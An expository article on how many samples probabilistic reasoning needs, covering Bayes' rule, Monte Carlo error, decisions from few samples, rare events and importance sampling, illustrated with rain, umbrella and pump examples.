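# How much sampling accuracy probabilistic reasoning needs

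## Samples, distributions and the Monte Carlo method

Probabilistic reasoning means giving each possible state of affairs a probability between 0 and 1, and using those probabilities to form expectations and make decisions. In most large problems nobody can work out the probabilities exactly, so statisticians and computer programs often rely on samples. They draw possibilities at random, the likelier ones more often, and use the collection to approximate the full set of probabilities. Some psychologists think people do the same. The University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project explores the idea that brains draw likely hypotheses one after another, without calculating probabilities at all. Every sample takes time or computing power, so it matters how many a reasoner needs and how good each one has to be.

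### Bayes' rule and its cost

A probability distribution is a list of possibilities with their probabilities, which add up to 1. Suppose it rains in a town on 25 days out of 100. Before a resident looks out of the window, their distribution for today is 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for dry. They then see a dark sky. Of the 25 rainy days, 21 began with a dark sky, and of the 75 dry days, 9 did. So 21 of the 30 days that began with a dark sky were rainy, and the probability of rain is now 0.7.

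Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. Gershman and Beck (2017), in *Complex Probabilistic Inference*, write it as

P(Z | D) = P(D | Z) × P(Z) / P(D)

where D is the data (the dark sky) and Z the thing one wants to know about (rain). P(Z) is the prior, 0.25. P(D | Z) is the likelihood, meaning how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true: 21/25, or 0.84. P(D) is the probability of a dark sky on any day, wet or dry, which is 0.30. Multiply 0.84 by 0.25, divide by 0.30, and the answer is again 0.7. The probabilities that come out, 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for dry, form the posterior: the probabilities of the hypotheses after the reasoner has taken the evidence into account.

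P(D) is the hardest term to compute, because it is a sum over every hypothesis that could have produced the data. The sum is trivial with two hypotheses. But *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), a paper on how many samples a decision needs, points out that the work grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, and that this number grows very quickly when hypotheses are built from parts. For example, there are three possible causal structures for two variables (A causes B, B causes A, or neither) and over 3 million for six. There are five ways to group three objects and over 100,000 ways to group ten. Some hypothesis spaces are infinite, such as the possible parses of a sentence under a grammar that lets clauses nest inside clauses. To keep its answers exact, a reasoner also has to go through the whole space again whenever new data arrive.

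### The Monte Carlo estimate

A Monte Carlo method estimates a quantity by averaging it over random samples. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* (2024) trace the modern method to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1935 simulated neutrons with pencil, paper and tables of random numbers. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam realised that the new electronic computers could do this work, and developed the idea with John von Neumann. Their colleague Nicholas Metropolis suggested the code name Monte Carlo, after the casino in Monaco.

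In the dark-sky example, a program could simulate many mornings, making each one rainy with probability 0.25 and then making the sky dark with probability 0.84 if the day is rainy and 0.12 if it is dry. It then discards every morning with a bright sky. The remaining mornings are samples from the posterior, and about 70% of them are rainy. The program never computes P(D), but it discards about 70 of every 100 mornings it simulates, and with rarer evidence it would discard nearly all of them. Practical methods therefore either draw from a more convenient distribution and reweight the draws (importance sampling) or take a random walk whose distribution gradually approaches the posterior (Markov chain Monte Carlo).

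How far off is the estimate likely to be? Let p be the true probability of rain and k the number of samples. Score each sample 1 if it is rainy and 0 if it is dry; the estimate is the average score. Its expected value is p whatever k is, so even a single sample is right on average. What k changes is the scatter. One score has variance p(1 − p), variance being the average squared distance from the mean. The variances of independent samples add, so the sum of k scores has variance k × p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by k, to get the average, divides its variance by k², which leaves p(1 − p)/k. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

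standard error = √(p(1 − p)/k)

For the resident's 0.7 it comes to:

| Samples (k) | Standard error when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.145 |
| 100 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.0046 |

When the probability of rain is 0.7, a single sample can only give an estimate of 0 or 1, and ten samples contain exactly seven rainy ones only 27% of the time. Each additional decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many samples. Because p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, 2,500 samples are enough to bring the standard error to 0.01 or less for any p, according to the notes from Carnegie Mellon University.

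That is slow, but the error depends only on p and k, not on the size of the problem. Lecture notes from the University of Arizona give the example of a network in which each link is present with some probability, and the task is to find the probability that a path connects two particular points. With 50 links there are over a thousand trillion possible networks. A Monte Carlo program generates some of them, checks each for a path, and reports the fraction that had one. If the true answer is 0.7, then 100 samples give a standard error of 0.046, the same as in the rain example.

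### Accuracy and origin

So far every sample has been an exact sample, an independent draw from the target distribution, which is the one we want to sample from. Real programs often draw from a distribution that is only close to the target, and the usual measure of closeness is the total variation distance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to each outcome. Suppose the target gives rain a probability of 0.7 and dry 0.3, while the program draws rain with probability 0.6 and dry with probability 0.4. Each probability differs by 0.1, so the distance is half of 0.2, or 0.1. Slides from a course at UMass give this definition and an equivalent one that is easier to interpret, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. A distance of 0.1 therefore guarantees that no event's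 probability is off by more than 0.1. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

Drawing more samples does not reduce this kind of error. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, split the expected squared error of an estimate into a squared bias, which comes from sampling the wrong distribution, and a variance, which comes from having finitely many samples. Ten thousand samples from the faulty program will give an estimate very close to 0.6. That estimate is off by about 0.1, which is also the standard error of an estimate from 21 exact samples. More than 21 exact samples will therefore be more accurate, on average, than any number of faulty ones.

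Where the distribution came from is a separate question from how many samples to draw and how close each must be to the target, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. The resident's 0.7 was based on records of 100 days, and someone without such records would have had nothing to sample from. But it is possible to sample from a distribution without being able to state it. The notes from Carnegie Mellon mention weather and climate models, which scientists can run forward to produce simulated outcomes although they have no hope of writing down the probabilities those outcomes follow.

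### Imagined rain and observed rain

In everyday use, a sample is something gathered from the world, such as the thousand voters in a poll. In the sections above, a mind generates samples from its beliefs, or a computer generates them from its model. *Sampling Data, Beliefs, and Actions* (Brockbank, Holdaway and colleagues, 2023) shows how the two kinds of sampling combine when someone decides what to wear to a party. Asking a few friends whether they are going is sampling data from the world. Imagining a few kinds of party, such as a pool party or an ambassador's reception, is sampling from one's beliefs. The person also samples actions, by comparing a few outfits from the wardrobe rather than every possible one.

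Only samples from the world bring in new information. If the resident imagined 10,000 dark mornings, they would learn very precisely that their own probability of rain is 0.7, but one look at a barometer might change that probability to 0.9. The distinction is less clear for memory, because a remembered rainy day was once an observation, and Brockbank and colleagues treat memory as a category that cuts across the others. Vul and colleagues note that the mathematics of the two cases is closely related, because both involve trading a better-informed decision against a quicker one. But deciding how much evidence to collect is different from deciding how long to think about the evidence one has, and the puzzle about small samples is mainly about the second.

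### What the samples are for

Suppose the resident only has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and finds getting soaked and carrying an umbrella needlessly equally bad. Then the resident only needs to know whether rain is more likely than not. Ten samples from the 0.7 posterior will contain more rainy mornings than dry ones 85% of the time, even though they give a poor estimate of 0.7.

Stating the probability is more demanding. A forecaster who wants to announce 70% with a standard error of one percentage point needs 2,100 exact samples. Whether anybody needs that precision is another matter. The physicist David MacKay argued in a 2003 textbook that about twelve independent samples are often plenty, in a passage that Gelman (2011), in *David MacKay sez . . . 12??*, quotes and endorses. MacKay's example is a manager who wants to know the expected cost of repairing 10,000 corroded pipelines.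 The actual cost will differ from the expected cost by something like σ, its standard deviation, however well the manager knows the expectation. Twelve samples pin down the expectation to within σ/√12, a bit better than σ/3, and the extra uncertainty raises the manager's typical error from σ to only about 1.04σ. (Gelman was puzzled by the number, since nine samples already give σ/3.)

A commenter on Gelman's post described where this reasoning fails. In an old steel truss bridge, one weak connection can bring down the whole structure, so finding twelve randomly chosen connections sound is no reason to trust the rest. Sampling imagined possibilities has the same problem. If a disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000, then 100 samples will miss it about 90% of the time, and someone who plans only around what appeared in the samples will plan as if it could not happen. Guarding against rare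 outcomes is therefore a separate use of sampling, for which twelve samples are too few.

### The puzzle of small samples

Statisticians tend to use many samples. Vul and colleagues cite one textbook's advice that 100 samples are often enough but that 2,500 or more may be needed to avoid discounting rare events. According to another textbook they cite, a sufficiently precise 95% interval requires 600, or even 3,746, independent samples. Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, produces 4,000 draws if the user runs four chains with otherwise default settings.

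An estimate can be more accurate than its use requires. Margossian and Gelman estimated how long patients took to recover in an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school, using two weeks of counts of pupils in bed. They ran the analysis five times with 4,000 draws and got a median of 1.85 days every time. Five runs with 40 draws gave medians between 1.79 and 1.86 days. This difference doesn't matter to the medical staff, who need to know that symptoms will probably last about two days. But Margossian and Gelman could tell that 40 draws were enough only because they had the 4,000 to compare them with. Checking an estimate takes more samples than making it, and Stan warns users when there are too few for a proper check.

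Even those 40 draws, worth about 20 independent ones because successive draws resembled each other, are more than people seem to use. Estimates from experiments mostly fall between one and ten samples, often at the bottom of that range. The average answer of a group follows the posterior closely, while individual answers scatter as if each person had drawn once or twice. The psychologists Mozer, Pashler and Homaei argued in 2008 that this counts against describing human thought as Bayesian. They needed two samples per person to fit the data, and wrote that if they had needed 20, they would not have regarded sampling as a qualitatively different account from the Bayesian one.

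## How good a decision from a few exact samples is

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei asked how well two samples approximate a posterior, and the approximation is poor. Vul and colleagues studied the decisions made from samples instead. They calculated how much more often an agent chooses wrongly when it has only a few exact samples from the posterior than when it knows the whole posterior. When the agent picks between two options, the difference is small, and a single sample gives most of the possible improvement over guessing at random.

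### Following the majority

Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel, and exactly one of them will be quicker. Let p be the posterior probability that the more promising route is the quicker one, so p is between 0.5 and 1. A driver who knows p always takes the more promising route and is right with probability p. The remaining errors are due to chance, so more thought would not prevent them.

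A sampling driver imagines k possible states of the traffic, drawn from the posterior, and takes whichever route is quicker in most of them. If k is odd there are no ties. The probability that the majority favours the better option is

q = Σ C(k, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(k − x), summed over x from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, x) is the number of ways to choose x samples out of k. The driver can be right by choosing the better option when it pays off, which has probability qp, or by choosing the worse option and getting lucky, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − p). So

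accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

For the resident with a 0.7 probability of rain, one sample gives q = 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. With three samples, q rises to 0.784, the sum of 0.343 (all three rainy) and 0.441 (exactly two rainy).

| Samples (k) | Majority favours the better option (q) | Accuracy when p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
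| 5 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Full posterior | 1 | 0.70 |

An agent that decides from one exact sample chooses each option with a probability equal to that option's chance of being right. Psychologists call this probability matching and usually consider it a mistake, because always choosing the more likely option would be right more often.

The excess error is the gap in accuracy between the best possible agent and the sampling agent. It equals p minus the sampling agent's accuracy, which comes to (1 − q)(2p − 1), the chance of picking the worse option multiplied by how much worse it is. When p is close to 0.5, the agent often picks the worse option but loses little by it, and when p is close to 1, it almost never picks the worse option, so the excess error is largest in between. With one sample, the excess error is at most 12.5 percentage points, at p = 0.75. With three samples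 it is at most 8.7 points, at about p = 0.68, and with five it is at most 7.1, at about p = 0.65.

### The average over easy and hard problems

An agent doesn't know p before it starts sampling, so Vul and colleagues averaged over it, treating every value as equally likely. They computed the averages numerically, but there is also a short exact formula. If all values of p are equally likely, then the number of samples that favour the first option is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k. Once s samples out of k have favoured an option, the probability that it is right is (s + 1)/(k + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. The agent follows the majority, and the size of that majority is equally likely to be any whole number from (k + 1)/2 to k, with a mean of (3k + 1)/4. Putting this mean in place of s gives

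average accuracy = (3k + 5) / (4(k + 2)), for odd k

The full posterior gives an average accuracy of 3/4, because p is then equally likely to be anything between 0.5 and 1. The difference is

average excess error = 1 / (4(k + 2))

The average shortfall from the best possible accuracy is 1/12 for one sample, 1/20 for three and 1/28 for five. Guessing is right half the time and the best possible average is 75%, so sampling can improve on guessing by at most 25 percentage points. The first sample adds 16.7 points, the next two together add 3.3, and the two after that add 1.4. A second sample on its own adds nothing, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. It takes 23 samples to come within one point of the best possible average.

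The average loss from deciding with k samples shrinks in proportion to 1/k, whereas the standard error of an estimated probability shrinks only as 1/√k. This is because k samples are likely to mislead only if p is within roughly 1/√k of one half. About 1/√k of all problems are that close, and the loss from a wrong choice in them is only about 1/√k, so the average loss is about 1/√k × 1/√k = 1/k.

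The average excess error is low partly because it includes easy problems. The worst-case excess error over all values of p falls more slowly, as about 0.17/√k, so keeping it below one percentage point takes nearly 300 samples, compared with 23 for the average.

### When thinking takes time

If sampling took no time, taking more samples would always be at least as good, so an agent should never stop. Vul and colleagues therefore assumed that each sample takes time. Let c be the time needed to act and move on to the next decision, measured in units of the time one sample takes. A decision based on k samples then takes c + k units, and the agent tries to earn as much as possible per unit of time.

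Because sampling takes time, it can be rational to guess without drawing any samples. Suppose acting and drawing a sample each take one second, and each right answer earns a dollar while wrong answers cost nothing. In 100 seconds, an agent that guesses makes 100 decisions, gets about half right, and earns about $50. An agent that draws one sample before each decision makes only 50 decisions, and would have to get every one right to earn as much.

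When errors carry no penalty, the reward per unit of time is the average accuracy divided by c + k. One sample beats none when (2/3)/(c + 1) > (1/2)/c, which simplifies to c > 3. Three samples beat one when 0.7/(c + 3) > (2/3)/(c + 1), which simplifies to c > 39. Five beat three only when c > 95.

If a wrong answer loses a dollar, guessing earns nothing on average, so one sample is always better than none. The average reward per decision becomes (k + 1)/(2(k + 2)). Three samples are now better than one when c is above 9, and five are better than three when c is above 25. In general, the best k is the largest odd number whose square is less than c.

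| Action time in samples (c) | Best k if errors are free | Best k if an error loses a dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 50 | 3 | 7 |
| 100 | 5 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 31 |

Vul and colleagues report that one sample is best up to a ratio of about 10 when the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, which agrees with the 9 derived here. When errors carry no penalty, they report that sampling becomes worthwhile at a ratio of 2, but their own assumptions give 3. The difference may arise because they evaluated only logarithmically spaced ratios, and it doesn't affect their argument.

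They suggest that a realistic ratio is around 10, since most trials in psychology experiments last a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds. They call this speculation. If it is right, people should use about one sample when errors are free and one to three when they are not. (At a ratio of exactly 10, three samples earn only 1.5% more than one, so it hardly matters which.)

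The penalty for errors matters more as samples take less time. When c is 1,000, sampling takes almost no time. Someone who always uses one sample per decision then earns 92% of the best possible rate if errors carry no penalty, but only 71% if an error loses as much as a right answer earns.

### Stopping early

If an agent plans to decide by the majority of five samples and the first three agree, the other two can't change its decision. Vul and colleagues tried two rules that avoid such unnecessary samples. In the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947, the agent samples until one option leads by T samples. In an accumulator rule, it samples until one option has T samples in its favour.

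Waiting for one option to take a lead, rather than drawing a fixed number of samples, can considerably reduce the number of samples needed for a given accuracy. An agent that waits for a lead of two chooses the better option with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). Averaged over all values of p, it needs π (about 3.14) samples and is right 71.5% of the time. An agent that always takes five samples is right 71.4% of the time.

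Even so, the best number of samples stays low. Vul and colleagues found that each rule, with its best threshold, used nearly the same number of samples on average. The flexible rules earned slightly more at high ratios, and no rule was best everywhere. When errors carry no penalty, they report, the average is zero or one sample at any ratio below 25, whichever rule the agent follows. That fits the simplest case of early stopping, in which the agent stops once two samples favour the same option, so it draws a third only if the first two disagree. This takes 2⅓ samples on average and starts to beat a single sample at a ratio of about 26, whereas always drawing three samples does so only at 39.

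### More options, and answers on a scale

Vul and colleagues repeated the analysis for 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, again assuming that exactly one was right and that every distribution of probabilities over the options was equally likely. One sample was still best over a wide range of sampling times. But as the time per sample fell, the best number of samples rose faster when there were more options, reaching 75 within the range tested. For a given time per sample, the best number grew with the logarithm of the number of options. Reaction times follow the same pattern, which psychologists have long known as the Hick–Hyman law.

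With more options, the first sample provides a smaller share of the possible gain over guessing. With N options, one sample gives an average accuracy of 2/(N + 1), and the full posterior gives (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N. For 32 options, a guess is right 3.1% of the time, one sample 6.1% and the full posterior 12.7%. The first sample therefore provides about 31% of the possible gain, compared with 67% for two options. Deciding after one sample may still be the best use of time, because it nearly doubles the success rate of a guess, but the decision is much less accurate than the optimal one.

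Many answers lie on a scale, such as how long to wait for a late friend. For these, Vul and colleagues assumed a bell-shaped posterior and a reward that follows a bell curve centered on the right answer. The agent answers with the mean of its samples. In tasks of medium difficulty, the best number of samples reached about 70 when each sample took very little time. The best number was one when the reward curve was much wider than the posterior, since any sample would then earn close to the full reward.

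They also recommend a single sample when the target is much narrower than the uncertainty, but their argument for this is weaker. They compare the task to aiming a ball of paper from the top of the Empire State Building at a bin on the ground. However small the expected reward from a single sample, averaging many samples raises it by as much as 41%. An agent that maximises its reward per unit of time should therefore take more samples if each one takes little enough time.

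### Squared error

A common way to score numerical answers is by the square of the distance from the truth, and there the price of using few samples is exact. Call the mean of the posterior μ and its variance σ². The best answer is μ, and since the truth is itself a draw from the posterior, as far as the agent can tell, the expected squared error of that answer is σ². The mean of k exact samples scatters around μ with variance σ²/k, independently of where the truth lies. The two variances add:

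expected squared error = σ² × (1 + 1/k)

Deciding from one exact sample doubles the smallest possible error, deciding from two raises it by half, and deciding from ten raises it by a tenth. This holds for any posterior with finite variance, even one that isn't bell-shaped. The same rule applies to MacKay's twelve samples for the pipeline manager.

The rule also holds for objects with many parts if the squared errors of the parts are summed. *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (2026) uses the case k = 1, the factor of two, in a proof about recovering a hidden matching from noisy data. Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter (2022) prove the rule for images in *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems*. They trained a neural network to generate varied, plausible images from incomplete MRI measurements. If the images are exact posterior samples, the squared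 error of one image should be 16/9 of the error of an average of eight. They tuned the network until it reached this ratio, because a lower ratio means that the images are too similar to each other.

Their results include a network with that fault. Averaging 32 of its images instead of using one improved a standard score of image quality by only 0.03 decibels. Exact samples would have improved it by about 2.9 decibels, and the network that Bendel and colleagues trained improved it by 2.6. The faulty network scored higher on single images, though, because each of its images was already close to an average. An average is a safer single guess than a sample from the posterior, which shows just one version of what the truth might look like.

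### Estimating the probability itself

Estimating a probability accurately can take far more samples than making a good decision. Jacob Bernoulli, who proved the first law of large numbers, wanted what he called moral certainty about the true probability of an event. Vul and colleagues describe this as odds of at least 1,000 to 1 that the true probability is within 1/50 of the measured ratio. Bernoulli's method required more than 25,000 observations. A modern approximation reduces this to about 6,800 in the worst case, which is still more than a thousand times the five samples that let the resident make the right umbrella decision 63% of the time, when the best possible rate was 70%.

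The textbook figures of 600 and 3,746 samples are large for a similar reason. The edge of a 95% interval is the point with 2.5% of the probability beyond it. The standard-error formula gives 3,746 samples for estimating that 2.5% to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, and about 600 for estimating it to within 1.25 points.

### What the result depends on

Vul and colleagues assume that the agent draws exact samples. To produce one, a computer may have to run a long random walk, and a person may have to do a lot of ordinary reasoning. Slow sampling means a low c, which favours using fewer samples, but even a single sample can take a lot of work.

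The assumption that every p is equally likely matters more. Extra samples are worth less than in the calculations above if p is usually near 0.5 or 1, and more if it is usually near 0.7. For an agent that always faces p = 0.7, loses a dollar for each error and has a ratio of 10, the best number of samples is five, not three.

The model also assumes that the agent can use the time saved on one decision to make another of the same kind, which is true of a psychology experiment but not of choosing a house. Samples can also be reused. Vul and colleagues note that someone who has thought of a general rule can apply it to many cases, so the effort of finding it is spread over all of them. If ten decisions draw on the same samples, the effective ratio rises tenfold. With a ratio of 10 for each decision, the best number of samples for the batch goes from one to five if errors carry no penalty, and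 from three to nine if they do. But further samples are worth less than the formulas imply if the world changes while the agent deliberates, or if its model of the world is wrong.

The analysis also assumes equal stakes. If a wrong answer costs twice what a right one earns, every decision with p below 2/3 loses money on average, and even an agent with the full posterior would do best to stall. The two kinds of error can also have different stakes. Suppose carrying an umbrella for nothing is a loss of 1 unit, getting soaked is a loss of 4, and the probability of rain is 0.3. The resident should take the umbrella, because the expected loss is 0.7 units with it and 1.2 without it. With one sample, they leave it at home 70% of the time, and their expected loss is 1.05. With four samples, a single rainy one is enough to justify taking the umbrella, so they leave it at home only 24% of the time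 and their expected loss falls to 0.82. An agent may need many samples before a rare, severe outcome appears in any of them.

### Why the first observation tells the most

The samples in Vul and colleagues' model come from an agent's own beliefs, but a similar argument applies to observations of the world. A traveller who knows nothing about a currency learns a lot from the first price they see and very little from the hundredth. If a coffee costs 4,000, a bus ticket probably doesn't cost 2 and a sandwich probably doesn't cost 10 million.

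We can make the argument precise for repeated trials of something with an unknown success rate. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, the first trial gives an expected 0.28 bits about the rate, the second 0.20 and the third 0.15. The expected amount never rises from one independent observation to the next, because each new observation is partly predictable from the earlier ones.

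However, a single example can show what is typical without showing how much cases vary. One person's income gives a rough idea of what people earn, but not of whether a few earn a thousand times as much. Examples are also not always random. A friend asked to name a snack will probably pick a very typical one, which is a better guide to the average snack than a random pick but a worse guide to the variety. And information is useful for a decision only if it could change the decision, so a single trial will not change the choice of someone who already has strong evidence for one option.

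### Ten samples and many options

A related problem is how to divide a small number of observations among many options. In *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that can make C trials in total. Each option has its own unknown success rate. The agent must assign all the trials before seeing any results, then picks the option that looks best. It can try many options once each (breadth) or a few options repeatedly (depth).

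If all success rates are equally likely and the agent tries M options L times each, the expected success rate of its final choice is

1 − Σ (s + 1)^M / ((L + 1)^M × (L + 2)), summed over s from 0 to L

For ten trials this gives:

| How the agent uses ten trials | Expected success rate of its choice |
|---|---|
| 10 options, once each | 0.67 |
| 5 options, twice each | 0.72 |
| 2 options, five times each | 0.64 |
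| 1 option, ten times | 0.50 |

By the rule of succession, an agent that tries each option only once can expect a success rate of at most 2/3 from the option it chooses. Finding more options that succeed doesn't raise this limit, because they all look equally good. With up to five trials, the best strategy is still to try a different option each time. Beyond that, the best number of options to try grows only as the square root of the number of trials. With 100 trials, Moreno-Bote and colleagues recommend trying ten options ten times each and ignoring the other 90 the agent could have tried, which gives an expected success rate of 0.87.

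The agent should switch from breadth to depth at about three trials when most options are good, and at about ten when most are poor, because it then has to look widely to find a good one. Uneven allocations do slightly better than even ones. With five trials, for instance, the best plan is to try one option twice and three others once. But the simple rule of one trial each for small budgets, and the square root for larger ones, lost at most about 5% of the reward when all success rates were equally likely, and about 10% when good options were scarce. If the agent can see some results before it places the remaining trials, it should start broadly and then concentrate on the options that have done well. Compared with this strategy, the square-root rule lost less than 9% of the reward.

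People's choices roughly match the model's optimal strategy. In *Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions*, Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues (2022) gave participants between 2 and 32 coins to buy sample apricots from up to 32 suppliers. Participants then had to order 100 apricots from one of the suppliers they had tried. They tried nearly one supplier per coin when they had two or three coins, but only about 0.4 per coin with the largest budgets. The number of suppliers tried grew roughly as the budget to the power 3/4. This is steeper than a square root, but the optimal strategy is also steeper over such small budgets. When good and bad suppliers were equally common, the optimal exponent was 0.73 and participants averaged 0.71.

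People adapted less than they should have when conditions changed. Where good suppliers were rare, people's exponent was 0.80 and the best exponent was 0.88, so they tried too few suppliers. Where good suppliers were common, people's exponent was 0.69 and the best was 0.61, so they tried too many. Both errors shrank in the second half of the experiment.

In a follow-up by Vidal, Damiani and colleagues (2025), *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, 40 participants spread one budget over 10 or 20 successive purchases, with two to four coins per purchase on average. The best plan is to spend about the same each time if good suppliers are common, but to skip the research on some purchases and do it properly on others if good suppliers are rare. Participants' spending varied more than was optimal in both cases, though they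 lost little by it.

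## Rare events and samples drawn from the wrong distribution

A wrong choice based on a few samples is usually only slightly worse than the best one, because a few samples lead to wrong choices mostly when the options are nearly equal. This reasoning fails when one outcome is rare and far worse than the others. If that outcome has probability e, the probability that k independent, exact samples all miss it is (1 − e)^k.

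### Missing the disaster

*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) uses the example of Russian roulette, in which the player dies with probability 1/6. Suppose surviving is worth 1 unit, for the thrill, and death is worth minus one billion. A player who decides by imagining a few sample games and averaging the results will refuse if even one is fatal. But the player accepts 83% of the time with one sample, 40% with five and 16% with ten. Refusing at least 99.99% of the time takes 51 samples.

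Rarer disasters take far more:

| Chance of seeing the event at least once | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 samples | 693 | 693,147 |
| 95% | 17 | 2,995 | 3.0 million |
| 99.99% | 51 | 9,206 | 9.2 million |

Estimating a rare event's probability takes many more samples than seeing it once. If a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, an estimate from 100 samples will usually be 0, and otherwise it will be at least 0.01, which is ten times too high. Such estimates average out to the true probability over many repetitions, but none of them can equal it. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true probability takes about 100,000 samples.

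### Choosing from a few observed outcomes

The same formula applies when the samples come from the world. Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, gave 265 students twelve choices, each between two gambles for small sums. One group read the payoffs and their probabilities. A second group saw only two buttons, which they could press to draw outcomes from each gamble for as long as they liked before choosing one to play for money. They typically drew six times from each.

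In one problem, students chose between 9 points for certain and a 90% chance of 10 points, which are worth the same on average. Only 18% of the students who read the probabilities took the gamble, compared with 78% of those who learned by drawing. Six draws miss a 10% outcome 53% of the time, so many of the students who drew had probably never seen the gamble give zero points. The difference reversed when the rare outcome was a good one. When the choice was between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32, 44% of the students who read the probabilities gambled, compared with only 18% of those who drew. Across all twelve problems, the share of students who chose the option favored by neglecting the rare outcome was on average 18 percentage points higher among those who drew.

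In ten draws, a 10% outcome appears less often than it should 35% of the time and more often than it should only 26% of the time. Small samples also make choices feel easier. Someone who draws seven times from the 32-point gamble has a 48% chance of seeing only zeros. They will then think the certain 3 points are clearly better, although the gamble is worth 3.2 points on average. Students who learned by drawing rated their choices as easier than the readers did.

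Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 such choices by over 6,000 people. When people decided for themselves when to stop, they took a median of 20 draws across both options, and in 36% of trials they never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. The gap between the two ways of learning averaged 9.7 percentage points, but it was about 20 points when one option was safe and nearly vanished on the same measure when both were risky.

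Small samples are the largest cause of the gap but not the only one. Hertwig and Pleskac gave a third group descriptions based on the frequencies a partner had observed, rather than on the true probabilities. This group's choices still differed from their partners' by 11 points on average. Wulff and colleagues also found a gap in trials where the observed frequencies were within 10% of the true probabilities.

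This is consistent with the finding that a few samples are usually enough to pick the better option. Hertwig and Pleskac calculated that, for 1,000 randomly generated pairs of gambles, choosing the one with the higher average after seven draws from each finds the better gamble 81% of the time. But that figure gives every mistake equal weight, even though mistakes about disasters matter more.

### Importance sampling

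An agent that samples from its own model can make a rare disaster come up more often and then correct for having done so, which an observer of the world often can't do. This method is called importance sampling. The agent draws from a convenient distribution, called the proposal, and gives each draw a weight equal to its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. It then multiplies each draw's score by its weight and averages the results.

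Suppose a pumping station has ten pumps. Each fails on a given day with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the station floods if five or more fail. The probability of a flood on a given day is 0.00163, or about 1 in 600. If a program simulates 100 days using these probabilities, there is an 85% chance that none of them will have a flood.

The program can instead make each pump fail with probability 0.5, so that 62% of the simulated days have a flood. Each failed pump multiplies the day's weight by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each working pump multiplies it by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A day with exactly five failures has a weight of 0.2⁵ × 1.8⁵, or 0.00605, and a day with six has a weight of 0.00067. Days without a flood count as zero. If 100 simulated days include 25 with five failures, 20 with six and 17 with more, the weights of the flooded days add up to about 0.166, and dividing by 100 gives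 an estimate of 0.00166.

Each outcome is drawn with its proposal probability, then weighted by its target probability divided by that proposal probability. The proposal probability cancels out, so the method is right on average. In the pump example, 100 weighted days are as precise as about 25,000 ordinary ones.

If the agent can't compute the target's probabilities exactly, it can divide the weighted sum by the total weight instead of by the number of draws. In the example of the resident who sees a dark sky, the program can simulate only whether each day is rainy and weight each day by the probability of a dark sky, 0.84 if rainy and 0.12 if dry, instead of discarding bright mornings. If 25 of 100 simulated days are rainy, their weights total 21 and those of the 75 dry days total 9. Dividing 21 by 30 gives the correct probability of rain, 0.7, without computing P(D).

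Unequal weights waste some of the draws. The usual measure is the effective sample size. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) defines it as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. The resident's 100 weighted days are equivalent to about 48 exact samples, more than the 30 left when the program discards bright mornings.

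The best proposal for a rare event would draw only cases in which the event happens, in their correct proportions. Every draw would then give exactly the right answer. But computing the weights would require the probability one is trying to find, as *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) points out. In practice, people use their knowledge of the problem to choose a proposal, or have a program learn one.

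### How many weighted draws are enough

A poor proposal rarely produces the outcomes that matter most. Those few that do come up have enormous weights, and the estimate depends on whether any of them happened to appear. The number of draws needed depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the proposal:

D = Σ target(x) × log(target(x) / proposal(x))

where the sum runs over all outcomes x and the logarithm is natural. It is the average log weight of outcomes drawn from the target, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that about exp(D) draws are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that the log weights of outcomes from the target stay close to their average.

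The faulty rain program from earlier, which drew rain with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7, has D = 0.02 and exp(D) = 1.02. Weighting its draws therefore corrects the error with almost no extra draws. Without weights, the error would remain however many draws the program made.

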